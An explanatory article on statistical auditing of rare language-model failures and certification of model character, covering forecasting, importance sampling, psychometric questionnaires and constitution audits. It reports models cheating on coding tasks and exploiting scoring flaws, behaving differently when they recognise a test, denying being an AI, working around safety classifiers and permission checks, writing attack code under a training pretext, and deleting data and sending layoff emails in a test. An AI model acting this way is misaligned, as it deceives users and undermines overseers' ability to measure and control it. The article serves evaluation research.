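Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated what to expect after a perfect test. Suppose we treat every failure rate as equally likely beforehand, and the system then runs for a time $t$ without failing. The chance that it runs for a further time $s$ without failing is

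$$\frac{t}{t+s}$$

The formula also works almost exactly for numbers of answers. After 1,000 clean answers, there is a 50% chance that the next 1,000 will be clean and a 9% chance that the next 10,000 will be. The chance that a day of ten million answers will be clean is about one in 10,000.

An engineer may have other reasons to trust a system, such as a simple design or a good record with similar products. But Littlewood and Strigini show that anyone who expects a system to run for a million hours without failing after testing it for only 1,000 must have believed almost the same before the test.

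*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied similar arithmetic to driverless cars. Road accidents in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need 12.5 years. Measuring that death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths or injuries. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough in theory, but Kalra and Paddock expect driverless cars to cause some.

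### How far ordinary sampling can go

A chatbot is easier to test than a car, because an auditor can generate answers quickly and without endangering anyone. The AI grader from the earlier example catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable answers. If a person checks everything it flags, it takes about 333,000 answers without a confirmed failure to show that the failure rate is below one in 100,000. The grader would flag about 6,700 of them, which one person could check in about three weeks at one minute each. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the same person would need more than six months.

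The 333,000 questions should all be different, and the result holds only if the grader catches 90% of this system's failures. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, described a similar problem in their own field. Over 20 years, faster computers had made very long tests practical, so doubts about the test equipment and the program that judges the results had become more important. Littlewood and Strigini also objected to being credited with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

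An auditor can detect rarer failures with the same number of answers by testing only risky questions. Suppose one request in 1,000 is about food safety. If 299 answers to randomly chosen food-safety questions contain no failures, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate on such questions is below 1%. Food safety then accounts for less than one failure per 100,000 requests. Establishing that limit by sampling from all requests would take about 300,000 answers without a failure. However, the auditor has learned nothing about the other 999 requests in every 1,000. To apply the result to the whole service, they would have to assume that dangerous answers occur only in response to food-safety questions.

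Another shortcut, multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards, works only if the safeguards fail independently. Butler and Finelli examined a system in which three teams write the same program separately and the computer follows the majority. If each program fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail together is about three in a trillion. At one run per second, the system would have about a one in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. Without the assumption of independence, that chance could be anything from zero to about 1%.

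The same problem arises if a chatbot writes a bad answer once in 1,000 requests and a filter misses one bad answer in 100. Multiplying the two rates gives one in 100,000, but that figure is right only if the filter catches this chatbot's mistakes as often as it caught the ones in its own test. If the mistakes are subtle enough to get past the filter every time, the true figure is one in 1,000. The auditor could check whether the filter catches 299 of the chatbot's bad answers without a miss. Collecting them would take about 299,000 answers, so this would be no quicker than testing the chatbot and filter together.

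### Forecasting from the worst questions

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for predicting failures in a large number of questions from a much smaller test. The method starts from a query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a new answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This is the same as $f(q)$, the failure rate on one question. A question may get 100 acceptable answers and still have a failure rate of one in 10,000, and the method uses differences between such small rates.

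1. Draw a few hundred questions at random from the population and estimate the failure rate $p$ on each.
2. Turn each rate into a score, $-\log(-\log p)$, which is higher for questions with higher failure rates.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, work out the share of questions that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line between the scores and the logarithms of these shares.
5. Extend the line to much smaller shares, such as one question in 100,000.

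Let $Q(n)$ be the failure rate that only one question in $n$ exceeds. The straight line then means that

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants from the fit. Suppose that one question in 100 has a failure rate above one in a million ($10^{-6}$), and one in 1,000 has a rate above one in 10,000 ($10^{-4}$). The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or by a third. The formula predicts that it will shrink by another third each time the number of questions grows tenfold.

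| Number of questions | Failure rate on the worst question | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | forecast |

The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximum values, such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow one of these, the Gumbel distribution. They can also use the extended line to forecast the share of questions on which the system fails more often than a chosen limit, and the chance of at least one failure in a given volume of use.

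For the main experiment, the researchers had a model write up to 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these questions and compared the forecasts with the actual results for 10,000 to 90,000 questions. They tested two Claude models from 2024, along with the versions of both from before safety training.

The forecasts of the failure rate on the worst question were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. The average error fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 test questions to about 20 with 1,000. The new method's forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one.

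Overall, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. For misuse forecasts from 900 questions to 90,000, the figure was 86%. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. A typical forecast was therefore useful, but an auditor would not know whether a particular forecast was badly wrong.

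The method did better at forecasting the share of questions with a failure rate above a chosen level. Its forecasts were off by a factor of six or seven, while the simpler method's were off by a factor of at least 2,000.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which the researchers could calculate directly from the model's token probabilities. That is fast, but a model can give the same dangerous information in many other words. In a smaller test, they therefore took at least 100 answers to each question from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. The forecasts for the worst question were off by a factor of only about 1.5. In some cases, no test question failed more than half the time, but a question in the larger set did. The method predicted this in 75% of those cases. These forecasts extended only to 10,000 questions.

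Jones and colleagues also forecast how often different system prompts would lead a model to choose a power-seeking or self-protecting action in multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts for the worst prompt were off by an average of 5 percentage points, though a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does as an agent.

All the forecasts assume that future questions come from the same population as the test questions. But people who want a harmful answer will change their approach when one fails, and the researchers did not test this. The line can also miss a rare kind of question on which the system behaves differently. Suppose one question in 50,000 comes from a group on which the system always fails. A test of 1,000 questions has a 98% chance of including none from that group, and the ten highest scores would then contain no sign of the problem.

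### Making failures common and correcting for it

Importance sampling takes a different approach. The tester makes an altered version of the model that fails much more often, collects its answers, and then corrects for the alteration. For one question, the estimated failure rate from $k$ answers is

$$\hat f = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(y_i)}{P'(y_i)}\,h(y_i)$$

Here $P(y_i)$ is the probability that the original model gives answer $y_i$, and $P'(y_i)$ is the same probability for the altered model. The function $h$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for an acceptable answer.

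Suppose half of the altered model's answers are failures, and it is 5,000 times as likely as the original model to give each of these. Among 500 answers from the altered model, about 250 are failures, and each counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. The original model's estimated failure rate is therefore 250/5,000/500, or one in 10,000. With 500 answers from the original model, the tester would have had only a 5% chance of seeing a failure.

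The altered model has to fail in the same ways as the original. If the original makes two kinds of dangerous mistake equally often, and the altered model almost never makes the second kind, the estimate will usually be about half the true rate, and the tester could not tell from the sample that it is too low.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to five small open models. They altered each model by shifting its internal numerical values towards those typical of harmful answers, and mixed in the original model's behaviour to keep the altered version similar to the original. For comparison, they collected 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests without altering the models.

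Those ordinary answers show that testing one answer per request can miss many failures. With greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An AI grader judged the answers, and some of the failures it counted are probably false alarms. A grader that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the model never failed. Olmo's 17.9% is well below that, which suggests that the grader's false-alarm rate was lower than one in 10,000.

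Importance sampling generally matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough for failure rates of around one in 10,000. The method also produced estimates far below one in a million, but nobody has checked those. At a rate of one in 10,000, the 10,000 ordinary samples used for comparison contain only about one failure, and the researchers left out requests with no failures in those samples.

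The researchers then had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated failure rate rose from about one in eight million with the original wording to 28% with the worst of the 25 rewordings, though Grok-3 may have changed the meaning slightly.

### Estimating a failure without finding one

Angell and colleagues keep the question fixed and let the answers vary. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) instead vary the input and run their models at temperature zero, so each input has one answer. They estimate how often a randomly generated input makes a particular token the model's top choice.

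They tested three very small models, with one, two and four layers, on eight kinds of artificial input. To find the true probability of each output token, they ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of input. They then selected tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and gave each method only 65,536 runs to estimate those probabilities.

Two of the methods used importance sampling to look for inputs that produce the token. Another two, which Wu and Hilton call *activation extrapolation*, used the model's internal values on ordinary inputs to estimate how likely the model is to reach values that would produce the token. One of these splits each set of internal values into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 runs provide about 4.3 billion combinations. Similarly, someone who has rolled two dice 30 times without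 a double six can still estimate its probability from how often each die showed a six. The dice estimate relies on the dice being independent, and the two parts of a model's internal values may not be.

Importance sampling gave the best results in these tests. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same models and inputs and found that importance sampling often estimated a probability of exactly zero for the rarest tokens, because it never found an input that produced them. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the known true probabilities. This removed the zeros, but an auditor can't make the same adjustment because the true probabilities are unknown. The method that recombines internal values avoided zeros but tended to overestimate.

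Parulekar and Liu's own method, a form of *multilevel splitting*, breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose the program starts with 1,000 sets of internal values and keeps the 100 that come closest to producing the failure. It makes varied copies of these, discards any that are further from the failure than all 100 were, and again keeps the closest tenth. If it reaches the failure after five rounds, the estimated probability is $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000.

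This method did best on two of the three models, and about equally well on the third, when overestimates and underestimates counted about the same. When underestimates counted much more, the method that tends to overestimate did better, so a safety auditor might well prefer it. The internal values the new method finds may not correspond to any text a person could type, and Parulekar and Liu describe its estimates as diagnostic evidence to be combined with other tests.

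Both studies predict a single token, but a dangerous answer usually contains many. Researchers have begun to apply related methods to whole texts. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, does this with a small model that writes children's stories.

### Searching for a failure

Red-teamers, who test a model by trying to make it misbehave, are usually searching for failures. Finding one disproves any claim that the system never fails in that way, but it doesn't measure how often the failure happens. Suppose a red-teamer tries 50,000 wordings, using each result to choose the next, and the last one gets a dangerous answer. These wordings are not a random sample of what users type, so the test doesn't show a failure rate of one in 50,000. Ordinary users may never type the successful wording if it contains a string of meaningless characters, but thousands of people may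 use it the next day if someone posts it online.

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can miss a failure because it looks in the wrong place or stops too early. It can also find failures too rare to matter in practice. The same is true of adversarial audits that test a model against its developer's written constitution.

Wu and Hilton give the example of a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into what looks like a random number. SHA-256, a common one, has $2^{256}$ possible results. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular result, but anyone can estimate its probability as one in $2^{256}$ by treating the results as random. A language model could likewise contain a failure that no red-teamer will find, but whose probability someone could estimate from the model's internal values.

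Any search method can become an importance sampling method if the tester can calculate how much more often it tries each input than users would. Estimates can also guide a search. Jones and colleagues used forecasts to decide whether a red-teamer should generate many questions with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. They were right 79% of the time when the two options differed by a factor of more than 100.

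### What an auditor with ordinary access can claim

Most outside auditors can send questions to a system and read the answers, but can't see its weights or internal values, so they can't use some of these methods.

| Method | Access it needs | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Ordinary | The questions represent real use |
| Extra sampling of risky questions | Ordinary, plus records of use | The auditor knows which questions are risky and how common they are |
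| Forecasting from the worst questions | Ordinary for higher failure rates, token probabilities for tiny ones | The same pattern continues beyond the test |
| Importance sampling of answers | Model weights | The altered model fails in the same ways |
| Activation extrapolation and multilevel splitting | Internal values | The fitted pattern holds for extreme values |

Angell and colleagues suggest that a future version of their method might work for an auditor who can only write the start of an answer and read the token probabilities. For now, an auditor who wants to use importance sampling on a closed model needs the developer's cooperation. The auditor can ask the developer to run it first on failures common enough to check by ordinary sampling.

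With ordinary access, the auditor can state an upper limit on the failure rate, such as "below one in 100,000, with 95% confidence, for questions like those users sent in October." For a service with ten million answers a day, this limit allows up to 100 failures daily, and the auditor should include that number in the certificate. The auditor can also list any failures found by searching, and repeat each of those questions to measure how often the system fails on it. The auditor cannot claim that a failure never happens, or that it happens once in a billion answers.

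Auditors can add a forecast if ten questions each produce at least one failure. Asking 1,000 questions 100 times each takes 100,000 answers, and a question with a 1% failure rate then has a 63% chance of failing at least once. If only three questions fail, auditors can ask the others more times. If fewer than ten still fail, they can't make the forecast because they have too few points to fit the line it extends.

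## Certifying a model's character

Companies promise that their models have a low failure rate on a set of questions, and also describe the models as honest, even-handed or careful. A model's *character* is the set of lasting dispositions it shows across many situations. People rely on that character most when they bring the model a problem nobody has tested it on.

An auditor can test a homework assistant's advice on food safety with questions drawn from last month's records. Honesty is harder to sample because it matters in too many situations to list, such as when a customer asks a chatbot whether she is talking to a person, a manager wants a flattering report on poor sales, or a programmer asks an AI agent whether it ran the tests. The auditor therefore has to assume that the untested situations resemble the tested ones. A claim about character also usually covers several traits, and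 a very polite model that often lies shouldn't pass just because its average score is good.

The spread of a model's behaviour matters as much as the average. Suppose graders score political articles from −1 (strong slant to one side) to +1 (strong slant to the other). Assistant A's articles all score 0, while half of Assistant B's score 0.8 and the other half score −0.8. Both assistants average 0, but every article by B is slanted. An auditor can detect this difference by averaging the size of the slant regardless of direction, which gives 0 for A and 0.8 for B.

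Auditors can give a model a questionnaire about itself, or put it in staged situations and compare its behavior with a written standard.

### Questionnaires

Personality questionnaires ask people how far they agree with statements such as "I worry about things", often on a scale of 1 to 5. They are easy to give to language models because software can ask hundreds of questions and record each answer as a number. Psychologists expect a test to be *reliable*, meaning that it gives consistent scores, and *valid*, meaning that evidence supports the way the scores are interpreted. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, argues that plausible answers from a model are not enough to show that a test validated on people is also valid for models.

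Average scores can be fairly reliable even when single answers are not. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), 50 models responded to three statements twice, with identical prompts, and gave the same answer in 70.5% of the pairs. For another 35 statements that appeared in more than one questionnaire, the models' average scores on the two occasions had a correlation of 0.915.

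Reliability also depends on what the tester changes in the prompt. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and morality. The answers stayed acceptably consistent when the researchers rephrased the statements or ended the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon. Consistency dropped significantly when they reversed the order of the answer options, especially for two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

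Asking all the questions in one chat can make a model look more consistent than it is. *CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with a 120-item personality questionnaire, using three wordings of the answer options. GPT-3.5-Turbo got the same score under all three wordings on only 12% of the questions when each was asked in a new chat, but on 70% when the earlier questions and answers stayed in the chat, where it could follow the pattern of its previous answers. Its personality scores also differed greatly between the two methods. For Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, the order of the questions made a significant difference. These models are now old, but an auditor of a newer one still has to decide whether to ask each question in a new chat, and report the choice.

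A model can repeat its answers consistently and still contradict itself. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with people on personality statements. People gave the same answer to a repeated statement about 73% of the time, compared with about 93% for Llama 4 Scout. But Scout gave contradictory answers to about 21% of opposing statements, for example by agreeing with both, compared with about 8% for people. The models were playing the part of survey respondents, so these figures don't describe their own traits, but they do show that an auditor can't infer a coherent trait just because a model repeats its answers. Another model, Gemma 4, failed to rate the item "Tell the truth" in 478 of 512 requests and asked for a phrase to rate, apparently because it read the item as an instruction.

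### Agreeing with everything

Some people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire puts to them. To detect this, psychologists mix forward items, where agreement indicates more of the trait, with reverse items, where it indicates less. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used the two kinds to separate a model's trait from its response bias. On a scale of 1 to 5, with a midpoint of 3, the estimates are

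$$\text{trait} = 3 + \frac{R_f - R_r}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{bias} = \frac{R_f + R_r}{2} - 3$$

where $R_f$ is the average answer to the forward items and $R_r$ is the average answer to the reverse items.

Suppose a questionnaire on honesty includes "I admit my mistakes" and "I lie when it is convenient". One model averages 4.5 on statements like the first and 1.5 on statements like the second, so its trait score is 4.5 and its bias is 0. Another model averages 4.5 on both kinds, so its trait score is 3, the midpoint, and its bias is 1.5. If the questionnaire had only statements like the first, both models would score 4.5 for honesty.

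Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. Response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, depending on the trait, but only 9% to 16% of the variation between people. Five of the models gave the same number for every item. The ten proprietary models had less bias than the open ones, though still more than the average person. Because the bias is so strong, the choice of items can change a model's apparent personality, and a company could choose items that produce the profile it wants.

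These percentages describe the differences *between* models. If training had made all 56 models equally honest, honesty could not explain any difference between them, and bias would account for almost all the variation. The result therefore counts more against ranking models by questionnaire than against the idea that a model has stable traits.

### Do the scores predict behaviour?

Jung and colleagues paired each of their tests with a task that people might give a model. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for male and female candidates, and software counted words associated with gender stereotypes. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to otherwise identical Black and white users, and the researchers compared how well-off those neighbourhoods were. For morality, the models gave advice on everyday dilemmas.

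The test scores did not predict behaviour in any of the three tasks. For sexism and racism, some correlations were negative, so models that looked less prejudiced on the test tended to show more of the unwanted behaviour in the task. A plausible explanation is that training teaches models to reject openly sexist statements, while a request for a reference letter doesn't mention sexism. The estimates are rough, because with 17 models a correlation of zero has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.48 to 0.48.

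Perhaps these tests fail because they measure human traits. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this with 300 new items about language model behavior, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five consistent traits, including caution and wordiness, so the questionnaire was very reliable by the usual internal measures.

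Contreras then collected 2,500 answers to ordinary prompts from the same models, and 151 people rated a sample of them for the same five traits. The average correlation between a model's description of itself and people's ratings of its behaviour was 0.09. For caution, the trait that people rated most consistently, it was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less cautious than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more cautious than average. The correlation for wordiness was higher, at 0.40, but even that was uncertain with only 25 models.

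Using AI graders could have hidden part of this gap. On a trait that roughly means being a responsive, engaged assistant, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings by AI graders but only 0.18 with ratings by people. A company that used AI graders to check this part of the questionnaire might conclude that it worked.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 endorses the company's written description of its character slightly more than Mythos 5 did. But Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and, when the harm seems low, more often follows system prompts that ask it to state a falsehood. An auditor who certified the model's character only by asking what it thought of its principles would have seen an improvement and missed these problems.

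### Auditing a model against its constitution

Anthropic calls its description of how Claude should behave a constitution, and OpenAI calls its equivalent the Model Spec. Both companies train their models to follow these documents, so auditors can use them as a ready-made standard. In *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested seven models against each document.

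1. They split each document into *tenets*, statements specific enough to test. Anthropic's constitution produced 205 tenets and OpenAI's Model Spec produced 197.
2. For each tenet, an AI auditor called Petri invented a situation that might lead the model to break it. Petri played the user and simulated any software tools, for up to 30 turns.
3. An AI grader scored the transcript of each conversation on 38 scales, such as deception towards the user.
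4. Other AI models compared the worst-scoring transcripts with the document and decided whether each one contained a real violation.

In one conversation, Opus 4.6 worked for a financial company under the name Megan Rivera. The user asked five times whether Megan was human, and the model denied being an AI each time. Anthropic's constitution forbids this when the user sincerely wants to know, but it also tells Claude to follow most instructions from the company that deploys it. Many of the remaining failures in newer models involved such personas. Others involved invented numbers or drastic actions by AI agents.

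The published rates are consistent with about one transcript per tenet. For example, 3.6% is 7 out of 197 and 7.1% is 14 out of 197. The table adds exact 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Document | Violations | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's | about 30 of 200 | 15.0% | 10% to 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's | 6 of 205 | 2.9% | 1.1% to 6.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic's | 4 of 205 | 2.0% | 0.5% to 4.9% |
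| GPT-4o | OpenAI's | 23 of 197 | 11.7% | 7.5% to 17.0% |
| GPT-5.2, low reasoning effort | OpenAI's | 14 of 197 | 7.1% | 3.9% to 11.6% |
| GPT-5.2, medium reasoning effort | OpenAI's | 7 of 197 | 3.6% | 1.4% to 7.2% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | OpenAI's | 5 of 197 | 2.5% | 0.8% to 5.8% |

The improvement from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.6 is much too large to be chance, but the difference between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 could easily be chance. If two models were equally likely to fail, ten failures would split six to four or more unevenly about 75% of the time.

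The effect of reasoning effort is less clear. GPT-5.2 failed nearly three times as often at low effort as without reasoning (14 failures compared with 5), but a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time if the true rates were equal. The failure rate also doesn't rise or fall steadily with effort. An auditor certifying GPT-5.2 should still test each setting separately, because a real difference of this size would matter to users.

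With one transcript per tenet, nobody can tell whether Sonnet 4.6 always breaks four tenets or occasionally breaks many.

The violation rate also depends on how the researchers divided the document into tenets. About two-thirds of Opus 4.6's violations were for denying that it was an AI, because several tenets covered that failing. Combining those tenets into one would have lowered the model's rate from 2.9% to about 1.5% with no change in its behaviour.

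### Whose idea of good character?

A model's result depends heavily on which company's document it is audited against. GPT-5.2 without reasoning broke 2.5% of OpenAI's tenets but about 15% of Anthropic's, while Sonnet 4.6 broke 2.0% of Anthropic's and 5.6% of OpenAI's. In one conversation, Sonnet 4.6 told a user about a developer's private instructions. This is a breach of confidentiality under OpenAI's document but is more likely to count as honesty under Anthropic's. A certificate of honesty therefore has to name the document that defines the term.

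The two audits also used different auditors. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the situations for Anthropic's constitution, and the cheaper Sonnet 4.5 wrote those for OpenAI's Model Spec. A better auditor may provoke more failures, so the failure rates of 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6 and 2.5% for GPT-5.2 do not show which model follows its own document more closely.

*SpecEval* proposes that, at a minimum, a model should satisfy its developer's specification when graded by the developer's own model. Failing this test shows a clear problem, but passing is weaker evidence because the model and the grader may misread the specification in the same way.

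Anthropic also tests how well its models follow its constitution. According to *Constitutional Adherence*, a set of notes on the method, an AI investigator receives 40 areas of the constitution where the guidance differs from what a generally well-behaved model would do. The investigator then creates situations where the model must choose between the two. A grader scores each transcript from −3 (a clear violation) to +3. The test covers 15 dimensions of behaviour.

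Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on adherence to the constitution, and later described Opus 5's score as particularly high. An average on this scale can hide serious failures. A model that scores +2 in every conversation has the same average as one that scores +3 in five conversations out of six and −3 in the sixth. To certify either model, an auditor would need the share of transcripts with negative scores, and preferably the whole distribution.

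Developers and outside auditors can also differ in how hard they push a model to misbehave. Opus 4.5 refused all 150 malicious coding requests in one of Anthropic's own tests. In Jakkli and colleagues' audit, it wrote about 600 lines of code for attacking industrial control systems after the auditor presented the request as training for security staff. The two results are compatible. Even for simple requests like those in Anthropic's test, 150 refusals are consistent with a failure rate of up to 2%, and they provide very little evidence about how the model behaves in long conversations with a plausible cover story.

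### How many transcripts 205 tenets need

Suppose an auditor wants to certify that a model breaks each of Anthropic's 205 tenets in less than 1% of conversations from a stated population. The zero-failure formula requires 299 clean transcripts per tenet, or 61,295 in all. But if the auditor certifies a model only when every transcript is clean, almost no real model will pass. Even a model that broke each tenet only once in 100,000 conversations would fail the audit 46% of the time.

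It is more useful to publish a list of the tenets that passed. With 299 transcripts each, though, every bad tenet has its own chance of getting onto the list. If a model fails 1% of the time on 20 of the tenets, there is a 64% chance that the list includes at least one of them. To be 95% confident that the whole list is correct, the auditor can divide the permitted 5% error among all 205 tenets:

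$$0.99^n \le \frac{0.05}{205}$$

This gives 828 clean transcripts per tenet, or 169,740 in total. The transcripts should come from different situations, because repeats of one situation tend to have the same result. Jakkli and colleagues spent about $9,000 on roughly 2,800 transcripts and some other tests, or about $3 per transcript. At that price, 169,740 transcripts would cost about half a million dollars, not including pay for people to check the grader.

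Even then, a model that broke every tenet 0.1% of the time would show no failures on only 44% of them. If the auditor instead collected about 1,830 transcripts per tenet and allowed up to five failures on each, this model would pass on all but two or three tenets, but the audit would need about 375,000 transcripts in total.

Cheaper audits support weaker claims. Each row of the next table assumes the auditor finds no failures and wants 95% confidence in the whole result.

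| Claim | Transcripts | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The average over all 205 tenets is below 1% | 299 | The model could always break two tenets |
| The average in each of the document's 19 sections is below 1% | 11,248 | In a section of 11 tenets, the model could break one about 11% of the time |
| Each tenet is below 0.5%, 2% or 5%, depending on severity | 78,295 | The model could break any of the minor tenets almost 5% of the time |
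| Each tenet is below 1% | 169,740 | The model could break any tenet almost 1% of the time |

Testing the tenets by section takes far fewer transcripts than testing each one separately, but it only makes sense if the tenets in a section are similar. A section on honesty might cover both telling white lies and denying being an AI, and a model could be excellent at avoiding the first but poor at avoiding the second.

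The plan based on severity puts 20 tenets in the strictest group, 60 in the middle and 125 in the last. It costs less than half as much as the uniform 1% limit and protects better against the most harmful failures. But somebody has to assign the tenets to groups before the test, because otherwise a company could move the ones with its worst results into the group with the loosest limit.

An auditor can also use a hierarchical model, a statistical method that lets the results for each tenet inform the estimates for the others. Suppose earlier audits suggest an average failure rate of 2%, and the auditor gives this prior evidence the same weight as ten transcripts. If a tenet has $k$ failures in $n$ transcripts, its estimated failure rate is

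$$\hat f = \frac{k + 0.2}{n + 10}$$

With 20 transcripts per tenet, a hierarchical model estimates a failure rate of 0.7% for a tenet with no failures, and 10.7% instead of the observed 15% for one with three. These adjustments usually make the estimates more accurate on average, and the test needs only 4,100 transcripts in total. But the method assumes that the tenets are broadly alike. If the audited model breaks one unusual tenet 10% of the time, there is a 12% chance that its 20 transcripts contain no failures, and the method will then report 0.7%. Hierarchical models are therefore good for deciding where to test more, but a poor basis for a guarantee about every tenet.

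### Provoked failures and ordinary use

Collecting more transcripts would not turn Jakkli and colleagues' results into failure rates for ordinary use. Petri tries to make the model break a tenet, and it can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A rate of 2.0% means this auditor succeeded on about one tenet in 50. A more persistent auditor might have produced a higher rate for the same model.

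To estimate how often users would see a failure, an auditor also needs to know how often the situation arises. Suppose one conversation in 5,000 includes a sincere question about whether a chatbot with a human name is a person, and the model denies being an AI half the time. Users would then get a false denial in one conversation in 10,000, or about 100 times a day on a service with a million daily conversations. An auditor can measure the 50% rate by asking the question in a test, but can get the one-in-5,000 figure only from records of real use.

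Jakkli and colleagues also searched for single prompts that reliably cause a violation. They found 106 confirmed violations by Sonnet 4.6, and 72% of these involved invented facts or figures. A search reveals weaknesses but doesn't measure how often users encounter them.

Unlike tests that provoke failures, monitoring real use shows how often something goes wrong in practice. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, and sometimes launching other agents with permission checks turned off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. That rate includes only the cases the monitoring caught, and Anthropic's staff may use the model very differently from the public. An auditor could report both kinds of result, since the provoked failures show which situations are dangerous.

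### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently when a conversation looks like a test. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests *evaluation awareness*. It is a particular problem for an audit of character, which depends on the model behaving in the test as it would elsewhere.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) measured the effect of telling a model that it is being evaluated, using a coding task that tempts models to cheat by taking a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of its attempts. When peralice added one line at the start saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it.

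This is one task, and peralice calls the research very tentative. But Fable 5.2 also cheated in only about 10% of attempts across a benchmark of such traps, compared with about 30% for the next best model. However, when peralice gave it an ordinary coding task with a flaw in the scoring, it exploited the flaw, so its low rate on the traps may partly reflect how easy they are to recognise.

To detect evaluation awareness, Anthropic has an investigator with access to a model's internals review each transcript from its behavioural audit. A grader scores whether the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect an important choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts from Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold for such an effect, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives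 little or no indication of whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

Suppose a model recognises the test in a share $a$ of transcripts. Let $f_{\text{test}}$ be its failure rate in those and $f_{\text{other}}$ its failure rate in the rest. The audit measures

$$F = a\,f_{\text{test}} + (1-a)\,f_{\text{other}}$$

Suppose a model recognises 43% of its tests as tests ($a$ = 43%) and its measured failure rate across all of them is 2%. If it never fails when it recognises a test, it fails 3.5% of the time when it doesn't. If it fails 4% of the tests it recognises, it fails only about 0.5% of the rest. With a million more transcripts, auditors could measure the overall rate almost perfectly and still not know how often the model fails when it doesn't recognise a test.

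Recognising a test can make a model behave worse, because it may treat the consequences as unreal. In Jakkli and colleagues' audit, GPT-5 was given a system prompt stating that it was working in a test environment, and it deleted a customer table and emailed 523 employees to say they had lost their jobs. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should act as if such effects are real, even in a test.

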